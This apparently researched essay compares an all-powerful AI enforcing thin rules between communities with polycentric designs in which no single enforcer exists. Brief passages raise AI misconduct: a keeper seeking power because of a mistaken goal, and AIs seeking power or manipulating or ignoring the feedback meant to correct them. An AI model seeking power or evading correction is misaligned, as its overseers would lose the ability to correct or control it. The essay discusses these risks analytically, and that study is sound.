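# Enforcement and cross-border harm when an AI guards the rules between communities

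## The idea of an AI that enforces rules between communities

Some people who write about the future of artificial intelligence hope that a very capable AI system could let many communities live side by side, each by its own values, under a few shared rules. The AI would do nothing but enforce those rules, so it would not tell anyone what to eat or which god to worship. The idea draws on political philosophy, where a version without AI is about fifty years old, and on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

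Alignment researchers often speak of giving an AI "human values". But humans disagree about what those values are, and an AI far more capable than any government could impose one side's answer on everyone else. The proposal is to avoid this by giving the AI rules for handling the disagreement and letting people go on disagreeing. This becomes difficult when one community's way of life affects people outside it, for example through smoke or an escaped virus. The question is then whether the AI can settle the case without deciding who is right about how to live.

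### First-order values and meta-values

A first-order value is a view about how to live or what is right, such as "nobody may eat animals". A meta-value is a rule about how people with different first-order values deal with one another, such as "anyone may leave". Suppose a vegan community and a community of cattle farmers share a valley. An AI with the vegans' first-order value would close the slaughterhouse. An AI with only the meta-value would leave it open, but if a farmer's daughter became vegan, it would make sure that she could move to the vegan community and that nobody forced her to return. It would do the same for a vegan who wanted to join the farmers.

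The framework is the whole set of shared rules, and the keeper is whoever enforces it. A federal government or an alliance of armies could be a keeper, but here it is usually an AI system far more capable than any community. Most versions of the framework include an exit right, which is a member's enforceable freedom to leave a community. The freedom has to be enforceable because a daughter with no money and nowhere to go can't actually leave, even if the rules allow it. A sovereign is a body that no other body can overrule or remove. An AI strong enough to make every community follow the framework might well be a sovereign, even if the framework has few rules.

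Meta-values have moral content too. Suppose the farmers believe that a child who leaves the valley loses her soul. That gives them a strong first-order reason to lock the gate, and a keeper that opens it has overruled them on something they care about more than cattle. So the defence of "anyone may leave" has to be that people with very different first-order values can accept the rule and apply it alike, not that it offends no one. This makes it a thin rule. "No army may cross a border" is probably the thinnest there is. A thick ruling depends on a contested first-order value. If the keeper closed the slaughterhouse because killing cattle wrongs the cattle, that would be a thick ruling, and the farmers would rightly feel that the vegans had won.

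### From Nozick to viatopia

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick described a framework for many utopias. Goertzel (2010), an AI researcher, sketched a "meta-society" of small city-states, and the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an archipelago of colonies of like-minded people in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), on Slate Star Codex. The idea returned in January 2026 as part of a broader one in *Viatopia*, an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research institute Forethought.

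Forethought's essay defines viatopia as a halfway stage in which a society is well placed to reach one of the best futures open to it. People can aim for viatopia even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) had already guessed that viatopia would have very low existential risk, room for many moral points of view to flourish, many futures still open, and thoughtful ways of making major decisions.

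A world of separate communities is only one candidate for the waystation. In a footnote to the newsletter version of Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill says that Nozick's and Alexander's schemes could be read as proposals for viatopia. Others give such communities a more central role. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) calls Nozick's arrangement arguably the closest thing to a consensus on what a good society after advanced AI would look like, but that judgement is based on a reading of a few overlapping research circles whose members largely read one another.

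None of these schemes requires an AI. MacAskill's essay names no enforcer, and the enforcer in Alexander's is a united government with an army. Goertzel raises the possibility, in the last lines of his post, that a benevolent superhuman AI could serve as the central government. Ramsahoye would give AI agents a smaller role, as delegates for each culture in a common parliament. The idea of an AI enforcer thus mostly combines a political design that needs a strong and impartial enforcer with a technology, developed separately, that might provide one.

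### Why some would give an AI meta-values

The simpler of the two main reasons is that people disagree. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Essential Scholars, 2023) explains that Nozick thought people differ too much for any single form of association to be best for everyone. If he was right, an AI that imposed one way of life would suit most people badly, even if its designers chose that way of life with great care. Alexander's favourite precedent, in Slate Star Codex, is religious freedom, which lets Catholics and Protestants live in the same country without first establishing which church is correct. A keeper with meta-values would extend that arrangement from churches to whole ways of life.

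Unlike a faction that loses an election, one that lost the contest to write an all-powerful AI's moral code might never get another chance. Anyone unsure of winning therefore has a reason to bargain and settle for a framework. Ramsahoye suggests that even a culture that would like to convert the entire world might agree, because a secure region of its own is better than nothing. But Ramsahoye also notes that such a culture could sign up and wait for a better moment.

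The other reason is that today's ideals may be mistaken. MacAskill writes in Forethought's essay that, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, people have designed perfect societies that look dystopian to their descendants, and he expects any utopia from our own time to fare no better. He made the same point to the podcast host Robert Wiblin in February 2026, saying that people who lock in today's best guesses forever risk preserving mistakes that nobody can see yet. An AI that had faithfully enforced respectable European opinion as it stood in 1700 would still be returning runaway slaves to their owners. People abandoned that opinion because they could argue, organise and replace their lawmakers, but an unbeatable enforcer of a fixed code would have kept the old rules in force regardless.

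This is a good argument against a frozen moral code, but it is less clear how far it supports a framework, because a keeper can freeze a framework too. MacAskill's list of what a viatopia might need includes both keeping a wide variety of futures possible and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the viatopian structures. Those aims conflict if the structure itself contains a mistake. Communities can also preserve their own mistakes. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one subsection of Ramsahoye's article, warns that a community which closes its borders to protect its culture also traps its members and cuts itself off from the moral learning that comes with meeting alternatives. Many closed communities could therefore each preserve a different error. So the argument from error favours a framework only if somebody can amend the rules and people and ideas still cross the borders.

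### One hundred communities under one keeper

In this thought experiment, one hundred communities of a million people each live under a single AI keeper. The keeper enforces one rule, "leave one another alone", which is enough to settle many disputes. If one community sends an army over a border, the keeper turns it back without needing to ask whether the soldiers came for God or for grazing land. Ninety-seven of the communities keep to themselves and give the keeper little to do, but the other three are harder to deal with.

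A community might burn cheap, dirty fuel because its members would rather be rich than free of soot. The wind then carries the smoke over neighbours who had no say. This is a spillover, an effect of one community's actions on outsiders who did not agree to it. Economists call it an "externality". Schemes of this kind have long faced this problem. Thousand Nations' *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009), a blog post about putting Nozick's framework into practice, pointed out that spillovers cannot be assumed away in real life, so the communities would need some way to settle disputes.

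When smoke from one community's furnaces drifts into another, the rule "leave one another alone" doesn't settle the dispute, because both sides can appeal to it. The neighbours want to be free of the smoke, and the burners want everyone, including the AI enforcing the rule, to leave their furnaces alone. The AI first needs an entitlement, the starting right that settles who must pay whom, and the rule is compatible with either side having that right. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the burners must pay them for the smoke or put out the fires. If the burners have a right to emit, the neighbours must pay them to stop.

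The keeper cannot forbid every spillover without shutting down the ninety-seven quiet communities too, because cooking smoke, road dust and the glow of street lamps all cross borders. It has to pick a limit, which means comparing a damaged lung with a lost job, or with a grey haze over a mountain that one of the neighbours holds sacred. People with different first-order values weigh these harms differently. Goertzel and Alexander both hand pollution to the central authority, but Alexander's example, carbon that threatens to destroy other communities, is an easier case than most smoke, which destroys nobody.

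Another community runs a laboratory that could make a weapon able to kill enormous numbers of people, but it has not harmed anyone so far. Its scientists may be working on vaccines, which take much the same equipment and skills as a weapon. If the keeper waits for the community to break the rule, it will act only after the weapon has been released, when there may be few people left to protect. If it steps in earlier, the keeper itself interferes with a community that has left everybody alone, based on a probability that the community will do harm.

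Here the communities may at least agree on the aim. MacAskill lists very low catastrophic risk among the things that would benefit a society whatever future its people want. But "very low" does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and a community that prizes medical discovery will accept more danger than one that would happily live without laboratories. The keeper also cannot find a hidden laboratory without searching for it, and it cannot know in advance which of the hundred communities has something to hide. If it enforces a rule against interference strictly, it could therefore end up inspecting every building in every community.

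The third community copies digital minds, which are minds that run on computers and may have experiences or interests of their own. Copying a file is quick, so the community can make a great many. It might set them to work and delete them in the evening. This sends no smoke across the border and puts no neighbour in danger, so on a simple reading of the rule, the keeper has no grounds to intervene.

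That reading assumes that the rule does not protect the copies, which is the point in dispute. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. If the copies have moral status, the community is deleting millions of its own residents, but if they lack it, the community is managing software and a keeper that interferes is a bully. The keeper cannot avoid this choice by doing nothing, since that leaves the copies under their makers' control, as if they were property. The exit right does not help much either, because the keeper must first decide whether a program that asks to leave is a member. Goertzel extends his city-states to "any kind of intelligent agent", but someone still has to decide which systems count as agents with a claim on the framework, and one community's answer may permit what another considers an atrocity.

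This case also has a spillover, though a less visible one. If the copies count as members, the copying community could soon outnumber the other ninety-nine combined. It could then ask for land, energy or votes in proportion, and its neighbours' shares would shrink because of a decision about moral status that they never accepted.

A keeper that wants to avoid thick rulings would therefore need thin rules for setting entitlements, stopping dangers before anyone gets hurt, and deciding who belongs to the framework. People's views on whether such rules can be written affect what kind of keeper they want. Supporters of a keeper with few rules want one AI to enforce a short list of thin rules, plus limits on the gravest spillovers and dangers, and to leave every other question to the communities. Opponents of any single keeper want to divide enforcement among many bodies that can check and replace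 one another, because they think an enforcer too strong to resist is more dangerous than the disputes it would settle. Supporters of a keeper with a substantive moral code think hard cases force any enforcer to make moral judgements, so they would rather have an AI that holds defensible moral views openly and acts on them.

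## The case for a keeper with few rules

The argument for a keeper with few rules predates the idea of an AI keeper. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) defended a minimal state, which only protects people's lives, liberty, property and contracts. He conceded in the preface that such a state may seem "pale and unexciting", and he wrote the last part of the book to show that it could also let every utopian try out their vision. He made this argument independent of his theory of rights, so readers who reject the theory still have to answer it.

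### Letting residents do the judging

Nozick argues that no single community would suit everyone. He lists Moses, Yogi Berra, Emma Goldman, Ayn Rand and some thirty others, and asks whether their ideal society would have marriage, private property or religion, and whether life in it would be safe or adventurous. Even people who share values weigh them differently, so any single community balances them in a way that some of its residents would not choose.

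Nozick then supposes that he is wrong and that one kind of society is best for everyone. People would still have to find it. With a "design device", they work out what the best society would be like and then build it. Nozick invites readers to picture cavemen designing the best society for all time. A "filter device" starts with many candidates and eliminates the failures. The framework works this way because people try communities and leave or change the ones they dislike. Some communities lose their members, and others are copied. People can also revive an abandoned pattern when conditions change, whereas evolution can't easily restore a lost mutation.

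The best reason to give a keeper few rules is that it then never has to decide whether a community is good. The residents decide that by staying or leaving. Nozick doubted that anyone could program a device in advance to reject all the communities that deserve rejection and no others. A keeper with few rules doesn't need such a program, since its main job is to make sure residents can leave.

The filter works only if people actually leave places they dislike. Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, doubts that they do. Americans can move to another state with a car and a rented room, but few move for political reasons, because they have friends, jobs and property where they are. So a full town may only show that moving is hard. The filter also catches only what residents dislike. A town can poison the river downstream and still pass if its members love living there. Nozick knew that his ideal model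 left out this kind of harm, because in the model one community affects another only by drawing away its members.

Nozick lets communities be as illiberal within their borders as their members wish. They may restrict books and sexual conduct, and a kibbutz may require members to share for as long as they stay. Essential Scholars gives the Amish as a present-day example. As long as the Amish hold nobody captive, outsiders have no grounds for forbidding their communities, even though outsiders tend to think that electricity improves lives.

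A keeper with few rules faces a harder case when a community changes after someone has settled there. Nozick admits that "leave if you don't like it" has less force than "don't join" against a person who has spent half a lifetime in the place. He proposes that newcomers write compensation into the contract they sign on entry, and the money could pay for a move. The keeper can then enforce the contract without judging which changes are bad, though this doesn't cover children born in the community, because they never signed one.

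Nozick's central authority stops communities from invading one another, rules on conflicts that they can't settle peacefully, and enforces each person's right to leave. That right is complicated when someone has trained as a doctor at the community's expense after promising to practise there, or is running from a punishment. Children are a harder case, because somebody has to make sure that they know what alternatives exist, while their parents may think it vital that they never hear of the sexually free community a hundred miles away. Nozick gives no rule for these cases. He doesn't assume that any set of principles is clear and complete enough to cover every problem, so he expects politics to continue. He also leaves open how to control an authority strong enough to do these things, saying that he has nothing special to add to the literature on federations and checks and balances.

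### Who can accept the framework

Nozick claims that almost every utopian can accept the framework sooner or later, including missionaries, since they want willing converts. The exceptions are people he calls imperialists, who would force everyone into one pattern. Ralf Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, defends Nozick's treatment of them without using a moral premise. A man who wants his own town run by scripture and a neighbour who wants hers run by vote can both have what they want, unless he also wants her town run by scripture. Bader argues that preferences about one's own community are the largest non-arbitrary set that everyone could in principle satisfy together, and that a minimal state is the most extensive state that never interferes with satisfying them. Even imperialists may run a town on their own principles, as long as they don't force those principles on other towns.

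Many moral views are about what happens in other people's communities. A vegan who believes that killing cattle is murder wants it to stop everywhere. A framework that satisfies only her wishes about her own town lets farmers elsewhere decide whether to kill cattle. So the framework can be neutral about how people live, but it is not neutral about whom or what a community may harm at home. Bader accepts that any framework imposes its ideals on people who would have preferred a different one, and he concludes that Nozick's arguments fall short of what Nozick wanted to establish.

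### The Strict and Loose Principles of Harm

Alexander arrives at a similar design by starting from a problem in liberalism. Liberal societies let people do as they like unless they harm others, and he distinguishes two readings of that rule. The Strict Principle of Harm lets the government act against violence and theft and almost nothing else. The Loose Principle of Harm also lets it act against indirect harms, such as a tobacco billboard that leads more people to smoke.

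Alexander is unhappy with both. The strict reading ignores real harms. When he was on a diet, his colleagues kept leaving open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, and it was little comfort that he was free not to eat them. But almost anything can count as an indirect harm. If one person claims that gay marriage will spread disease, and another that religious schools will produce hate crimes, each has a reason to ban what the other cares about most. They can argue over the evidence, but Alexander warns that such arguments never end, and that the more powerful group gets its way in the meantime.

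Alexander wants a neutral rule because it ends the dispute without settling who is right, as religious freedom does for churches. The rule can't come from the Bible or from *Atlas Shrugged*, because that would mean judging every philosophy by the standards of one. In the archipelago, each community can follow as loose a principle of harm as its members like, and could use it to ban doughnuts in the lounge, for example. Something closer to the strict principle governs relations between communities.

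### UniGov, duty by duty

Alexander calls the archipelago's united government UniGov. It begins by banning war. Every community contributes to a military whose only job, at first, is to stop them from invading one another. UniGov soon also uses the military to force communities to stop harmful spillovers such as dangerous carbon emissions.

UniGov also enforces each community's choice of how much outside information to let in. Feminists can keep all media that objectifies women out of their community, and nobody may bring televisions to a community that has given up modern technology.

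Alexander says UniGov's most important task is protecting people born into a community they would not have chosen. His example is the atheist, lesbian daughter of conservative Christians. She can go to a UniGov embassy, ask to leave and fly out for free, and UniGov will destroy the city if anyone there tries to stop her or threatens her family. Alexander mentions no exception for adults who sign away the right to leave, but Nozick would allow one, since he believes a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery.

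A younger child may not know that she can ask to leave. UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends every child a teacher, who describes the other communities, gives a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world" and explains how to leave her own. The list of communities always starts with the capital, which UniGov runs itself as an inoffensive option for people who don't want to go anywhere in particular.

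UniGov's remaining duty is to tax certain people who leave a community. Parents could raise their children in a community with high taxes and excellent schools, then move to one with low taxes once the children had grown up. UniGov would charge such people a higher rate in their new home and send the money to the old one. Alexander points out that the lesbian daughter might then be funding the town that oppressed her, so he suggests that UniGov could keep the money instead.

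### Goertzel's meta-society

Goertzel proposes a shorter list of rules in his post for IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics. His city-states may not imprison people or invade or rob one another. A central government collects a low tax, polices these rules and protects the environment. A computer algorithm could allocate land to new groups, to avoid unfairness and corruption. A city-state that loses too many residents could lose its land.

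He also sketches a proof that this arrangement is nearly as good as any could be. He takes the idea from AIXI, an algorithm that the AI researcher Marcus Hutter proved to be optimally intelligent if it has unlimited computing power. AIXI searches through every possible program for the best way to act, and the meta-society searches through social orders in a similar way. If some social order X were better than the meta-society, people would come to see this and could build X inside it, using one city-state or several that cooperate. After a while the meta-society would closely resemble X, so X can only be slightly better.

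Goertzel himself says that the proof has plenty of loopholes. One is that X has to be something a group can build for itself. People who want a world in which nobody anywhere keeps slaves can't build it on their own land while slavery continues on the next plot. The proof also assumes that there is so much good land that nobody needs to fight over it, and so many natural resources that one city-state's pollution, such as the furnace smoke, doesn't matter to another.

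The other assumption is that either all the agents are roughly equal in power and intelligence, or any super-powerful ones are willing to obey the central government. Goertzel expects plentiful resources because he thinks technology will make land and materials less scarce, but he gives no similar reason to expect obedience. He says only that his argument would hold if a superhuman AI arrived and chose to respect the arrangement. If a benevolent AI became the central government, as he suggests, it would no longer have to obey one, but everyone would still depend on its willingness to follow the rules.

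### The Sysop Scenario

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, had already imagined an AI in that position. In his Sysop Scenario (short for "system operator"), a benevolent superintelligence becomes the operating system of the solar system. Separate communities might still exist on top of it, but Yudkowsky doubted they would, because such a future didn't seem strange enough to be real.

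Yudkowsky starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are minds running on computers and live in independent "polises". He imagines many superintelligent AIs each founding a polis with its own definition of goodness. Most might be kind, but he argues that one would eventually be an aggressor that devours everyone without impregnable defences. Such defences would create a problem he considers even worse. The rulers of a sealed polis could create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody outside could intervene. A single enforcer underneath every polis would prevent both the aggression and the torture.

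Yudkowsky wanted this enforcer, the Sysop, to be almost invisible. People could do anything they liked with the matter they controlled, but an attempt to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house would fail, like a computer command that returns an error. The Sysop would even keep a presence among people who stayed on Earth with old technology, to make sure that none of them created an AI to torment on a home computer. This is much more intrusive than stopping armies at a border, because the Sysop has to know what is running on the computer and judge whether it can suffer.

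Yudkowsky didn't want programmers to build the scenario in. He expected a good AI to choose it if the facts supported it, and to choose many independent civilisations instead if, for example, no single entity could be trusted with power. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he later updated his account of what a friendly AI should aim for.

### What an AI would add

UniGov needs soldiers, teachers and embassy clerks, and an AI could monitor people better than they can. In Alexander's example, a lesbian daughter has to reach an embassy before anyone can help her, whereas a Sysop would already have detected that her parents had locked her in. Human officials could match that only with an enormous police force. But expense is one of the things that limits how much governments watch people, and a keeper that could monitor everyone cheaply would not have that limit.

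An AI could also be more consistent. A neutral rule stops being neutral once officials bend it for their friends, and a single system could apply one reading of the rule to all one hundred communities, with no friends or relatives to favour. But it would also apply a mistaken reading to all of them. Nozick points out that people often can't list the exceptions to a principle in advance, although they recognise them when they see them. An AI that sticks to the letter of its rules will miss those cases. If it makes exceptions, the communities are relying on its judgement again.

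The boldest claim is that an AI would have no desire to rule. Yudkowsky argued that people fear power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, and he saw no good reason to fear the same from minds in general. A UniGov general might use the army to make himself king, but an AI has no ancestors who left more children by ruling their tribe. Yudkowsky made his conclusion strictly conditional on the claim that power corrupts only humans. His evolutionary argument can't establish that claim, because an AI might seek power for another reason, such as to achieve a goal its designers gave it by mistake.

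Nozick has a more modest argument that doesn't depend on the guardian's character. A minimal state can't hand out economic favours, so there is little to gain by capturing it, and it should attract fewer ambitious people than a large one. This argument works less well for an AI keeper, which may have few duties but needs enough strength to defeat any community. Whoever captured the keeper would have that strength too.

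### Counting the duties beyond non-aggression

UniGov does more than Alexander says. He writes that it does very little, and that apart from its work with children and its evening out of taxes, it just prevents communities from using force against each other. The ban on war is a rule against aggression, and so is the rule that nobody may hold a person captive, although the free flight is a public service. Carbon that destroys a neighbour is close to an attack, but for lesser pollution UniGov has to set a limit and decide who is entitled to what. The media ban goes further, because a television programme doesn't injure or rob anyone. Three of the six duties (the media ban, the lessons and the tax on leavers) therefore fall outside the Strict Principle of Harm, and the duty on spillovers falls partly outside it. Later in the essay, discussing separate black and white communities, Alexander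 also calls for taxes that redistribute money from richer communities to poorer ones.

Defenders can reply that the extra duties protect people's ability to live in the community they prefer. The media ban lets feminists keep out pornography and Christians keep out atheist broadcasts, without UniGov having to decide which is harmful. The tax keeps a community with generous schools from going bankrupt because of people who use them and leave. Nozick would base such debts on an explicit agreement, which gives the keeper less to do because it only enforces a promise and doesn't have to set a tax rate. He also rejects the idea that a rule is biased merely because it burdens some people more than others. A ban on rape burdens only would-be rapists, but it would be absurd for them to call it biased, because the ban is independently justified. That reply is convincing when nearly everyone accepts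 the justification, as they do in his example.

The lessons are harder to defend in this way. They support the exit right, because a child who has never heard of anywhere else can't ask to go there. But they also override the media ban, since parents who keep out all outside information must still admit a UniGov teacher. Writers who broadly agree about the framework disagree about how to inform children. Nozick thinks that someone must do it, but he doesn't say how. Goertzel considered giving all citizens free access to outside media and decided this would impose too much on the city-states, because what some people consider education, others consider brainwashing. Nozick's later view also fits badly with compulsory lessons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* reports that he wrote in 2001 that a society should coercively demand only an "ethics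 of respect", a set of negative rights (rights against interference).

As Alexander describes it, UniGov's lesson is a thick ruling, because somebody has to decide which beliefs count as brainwashing before a teacher can offer a view of the world without them. A defender could limit the lesson to telling every child that other communities exist, where they are and how to reach them, with nothing about God, sex or evolution. Christian parents might still resent the teacher's visit, but they would know that children in the atheist community were getting the same lesson, including how to reach the Christian community.

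## The case for having no single keeper

Even a keeper with few rules has to be stronger than every community it protects, and some writers conclude that nobody should create one. They propose instead that the hundred communities, with no AI above them, watch one another, punish breaches together and defend any community that is attacked. Most of these writers still give AI a large part in this, but as many separate systems that answer to different people.

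### Polycentric governance

Political scientists call this arrangement polycentric, meaning it has many centres of authority. The centres divide the power to make rules, monitor whether people follow them and punish those who don't. A river might have a farmers' association that shares out the water, a town that tests it and a court that fines polluters. None of the three governs the river alone, and each can complain about the others.

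The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying such arrangements. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), challenged the presumption that governments always look after shared resources better than the people who use them. Her evidence included large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and of forests around the world. In experiments where people harvested from a common pool, letting them talk to each other reduced overharvesting, although game theory predicted it would make no difference.

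Ostrom described her early work on California's polycentric water industry as formative. One of her cases was the West Basin, a body of groundwater near Los Angeles. Companies and towns were pumping out water faster than it was naturally replenished, and seawater was seeping in from the coast. Each pumper had a reason to carry on, because a neighbour could take whatever it left in the ground. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom explained how the pumpers went to court, negotiated a limit for each user and had the court make the limits binding. A monitor called a watermaster then published how much each of them had pumped every year, so the others could see if anyone exceeded their limit.

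The pumpers wrote their own limits, and publicity did much to enforce them. But a court also backed the limits, and the state of California backed the court. So the West Basin is good evidence that users can make and monitor their own rules, but weaker evidence that they can enforce them without a higher authority. The hundred communities could set up their own court, but they would still need someone to carry out its judgments.

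### Living together without agreeing

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, apply Ostrom's ideas to AI. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They object to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree about ethics. They compare it to the axiom about parallel lines in geometry. Dropping that axiom gives a different but consistent geometry, and they think AI researchers can likewise drop convergence and build a theory of safety that treats disagreement as permanent.

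They point out that many disagreements survive education, information and time to think. A framework has to work while people are still talking, so for practical purposes it's enough that disagreement lasts a long time, even if a thousand years of ideal conversation might end it.

Leibo and colleagues think conventions, norms and institutions such as courts and legislatures hold societies together when people don't share values. Two parties can pass a budget without either converting the other. People obey rulings they dislike, whether because they respect the process, benefit from the system as a whole, are in the habit of obeying or fear force. The example of force is the US federal government's enforcement of the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated schools. This example is awkward for opponents of a single keeper, because a central power overruled local communities on a contested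 moral question, and few people now wish it had held back.

On this view, the danger is that one party gains overwhelming power. Leibo and colleagues expect some AIs and some humans to seek power, and they doubt that anyone can rid all of them of that drive. They would rather build institutions that stop any single entity, or any tightly knit coalition, from becoming so powerful that it can ignore everyone else.

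They offer four design principles. Contextual grounding means an AI system should take into account where it is and whom it is dealing with. Community customization lets each community shape the norms of the systems it uses, within limits set by the wider society. In the valley, for example, the vegans' AI might refuse to plan a barbecue that the farmers' AI would help with. Continual adaptation means a system keeps learning from approval and disapproval, as people do. Polycentric governance divides decisions about AI behaviour among users, developers, platforms and regulators, each with a defined role.

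These principles suit AI assistants better than armies. Leibo and colleagues ask what happens when an AI becomes able to manipulate or ignore the feedback meant to correct it. They say designers should build decentralised feedback mechanisms that get stronger under attack, but they don't explain how. They also allow for many local versions to branch off from one general model, whose provider maintains the basic safety guardrails. If all hundred communities used versions of the same model, its provider could become a keeper without anyone appointing it.

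### Agents that bargain over harm

Séb Krier, a co-author of that paper, gives a more detailed proposal for spillovers in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), so the two works are not independent. He imagines that everyone has a personal AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap. It usually isn't, because someone has to find everyone affected, agree on terms and make sure people keep to them. Krier thinks AI agents could do nearly all of this for pennies.

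Suppose a family has a child with asthma. Their agent announces a high price for driving a diesel truck down their street, and the truck's agent either pays it or picks another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the price to zero. When a factory proposes to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 poor residents could form a coalition almost instantly and demand a single price. Today, organising might take the residents months. To deter people from holding out for absurd sums, members would privately state the least they would accept, and software would turn the answers into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. For some community decisions, Krier would give each person an equal vote, whatever their wealth.

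In the second half of the essay, Krier leaves a good deal to the state. If the trucking company refuses to pay, a court has to make it. Krier leaves entitlements to existing law, which democratic politics can change, and leaves criminal justice and constitutional rights to the state. Each agent operates within three layers of rules. The law is the outermost, followed by the rules of the company that provides the agent and then the user's wishes.

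Krier admits that the agents can do little to stop a person who wants to release a pathogen, because nobody can bargain with such a person. He would have the state prohibit catastrophic actions like this outright, although he thinks AI could help it coordinate faster. He calls this slimmer state a "framework guarantor", which is close to what supporters of a keeper with few rules want. His agents would settle many disputes that might otherwise reach the keeper, but they would not replace it.

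He also acknowledges a problem that the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem. A ruler can promise not to seize people's property, but no outside body can enforce a contract against a sovereign. Krier hopes that public prices would make theft easier to see and that automated audits would make corruption harder to hide. These measures help only if officials have reason to fear exposure. The state he describes is also a national one, whereas the hundred communities share no court that could make the factory pay. Krier says only that agents might one day help with disputes between states.

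### Local stewards

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, comes closer to doing without a keeper. Tang's DeepMind talk, *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, borrows the idea of the *kami*, a spirit in the Japanese Shinto tradition that may belong to one river or one forest. An AI steward of a river would look after the river and not try to run the forest. Tang doesn't expect stewards to stay within such limits on their own. Engineers would have to cap each steward's resources, set a date for it to shut down and bind it to agreements not to expand. Any wider role would need fresh democratic approval.

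Federation and subsidiarity govern how the stewards deal with one another. Under federation, they agree on common rules, much as countries agree on trade law. Under subsidiarity, a problem goes to the most local level that can solve it, so a national AI helps a city only with what the city can't manage. Tang says in a transcript on archive.tw that the stewards have relationships with one another but no overlord. Tang repeated the idea in another archive.tw transcript from July 2026, describing bounded systems that build bridges between communities and don't try to optimise an abstract metric.

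Taiwan has tried some of the methods such a federation would need. In 2015 it used Polis, a tool that lets people agree or disagree with statements but not reply to them, in a dispute over Uber. Polis highlights statements that appeal to people on both sides, and within three weeks the process produced principles that later became law. More recently, 447 citizens met at 44 virtual tables to discuss fraudulent advertisements that used deepfakes. Their proposals, which included making platforms liable for the full amount stolen, won more than 85 percent support across party lines, and the legislature acted within months. Tang's examples show that people who disagree can write rules together when someone structures the conversation well. But they are weaker evidence about a world without a keeper, since a legislature turned the proposals into law and a state could enforce them.

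A commenter on the talk asked about a harder case. Suppose a local AI persuades everyone in its community that suffering is good, and they start producing as much of it as possible. May the other AIs invade? If not, may they send persuasive messages, or cut off materials the community needs? Under federation, there is no answer until the members agree on one. Subsidiarity seems to favour leaving the community alone, because its members don't believe they have a problem. Even if the others agreed to act, they would have to make a thick ruling about whose suffering counts.

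### The argument against a single dominant AI

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of a book on cooperation and technology, argues most directly against putting one AI in charge. One of its two objections concerns the period before such an AI exists. If a government with nuclear weapons believed that a rival was about to build an AI able to take over the world, it would have a reason to attack first, even if such an AI were impossible to build.

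This objection also applies to a benevolent keeper. A general in a rival country may be unable to check that the keeper is benevolent, and even a benevolent keeper with very few rules would end his country's independence. The objection is weaker if the great powers build the keeper jointly and can all inspect it.

The other objection is about goals. Philosophers have never settled what is good for humans, and the Foresight Institute sees little reason to think that any answer they reached would suit other kinds of mind. It therefore wants a system that doesn't require agreement on goals. Its model is the United States Constitution, which sets institutions with limited means and conflicting aims against each other. The Institute says the framers were trying to avoid tyranny more than to build an ideal government. If every AI is a small player among many, it needs the others' cooperation and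 so has a reason to uphold the rules, whatever its goals. To guard against violence, the Institute proposes a shield of "mutually watching watchers".

The Constitution is an odd precedent for a world with no keeper, because it divides power within a federal state that can deploy an army. It is more useful as a guide to building any powerful institution, including a keeper.

### How mutual enforcement would work

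These writers' proposals supply most of the parts of a procedure for enforcing rules without a keeper, though none of the writers sets out a full one. All hundred communities have agreed that no army may cross a border. Suppose that one of them, Arden, gathers armed drones near its border with Brook.

The others must first detect the drones. Each community runs its own sensors and AI systems, so Arden can't hide the drones from everyone by corrupting one system. Activity inside laboratories is harder to detect, because communities don't want rivals looking through them. The Foresight Institute describes a way for inspectors to test an AI model on site and receive only the results, without learning how the model works. A community might admit inspectors on those terms, though the Institute says these methods currently cost too much to use on a large scale.

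The communities then need shared evidence. Brook says the machines are weapons, while Arden says they spray crops. If a dozen communities that dislike one another publish the same readings, a false accusation is hard to organise, and everyone can see who is cheating, as in the West Basin. But Leibo and colleagues observe that societies differ over what counts as proof. Some trust repeatable tests, while others trust scripture or the wisdom of elders. The hundred communities would have to choose a common standard before the dispute began. They could probably agree on one for counting drones, but would struggle to agree on how to tell whether a digital mind is in pain.

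If Arden ignores a warning, the others impose joint sanctions. They might stop trading with it and later cut off its energy or its network connections. Communities could commit in advance by programming AI agents to start an embargo once the evidence meets the agreed standard. The Foresight Institute suggests making the code of such agents public, so that each side can check that the other will keep its promise. Arden can also read the code and see which sanctions an attack would trigger.

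The last step is defence. If Arden attacks Brook anyway, the other ninety-eight communities treat it as an attack on themselves. When communities are about equally strong, Arden is outnumbered ninety-nine to one, which should deter it from attacking.

Because nobody can order the communities to act, they will tend to punish only what many of them think is wrong. They would readily enforce a rule against invasion, but probably not one against slaughterhouses. Mutual enforcement therefore tends to produce thin rules without anyone having to define "thin". But punishment depends on how many powerful communities object, not on whether they are right. Seventy communities that despise a harmless sect can ruin it with an embargo, and a million copied minds may have no community to object on their behalf. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *A theory of appropriateness with applications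 to generative artificial intelligence* that a shared sense of what is appropriate can also keep bad behaviour in place.

### Free-riding on sanctions

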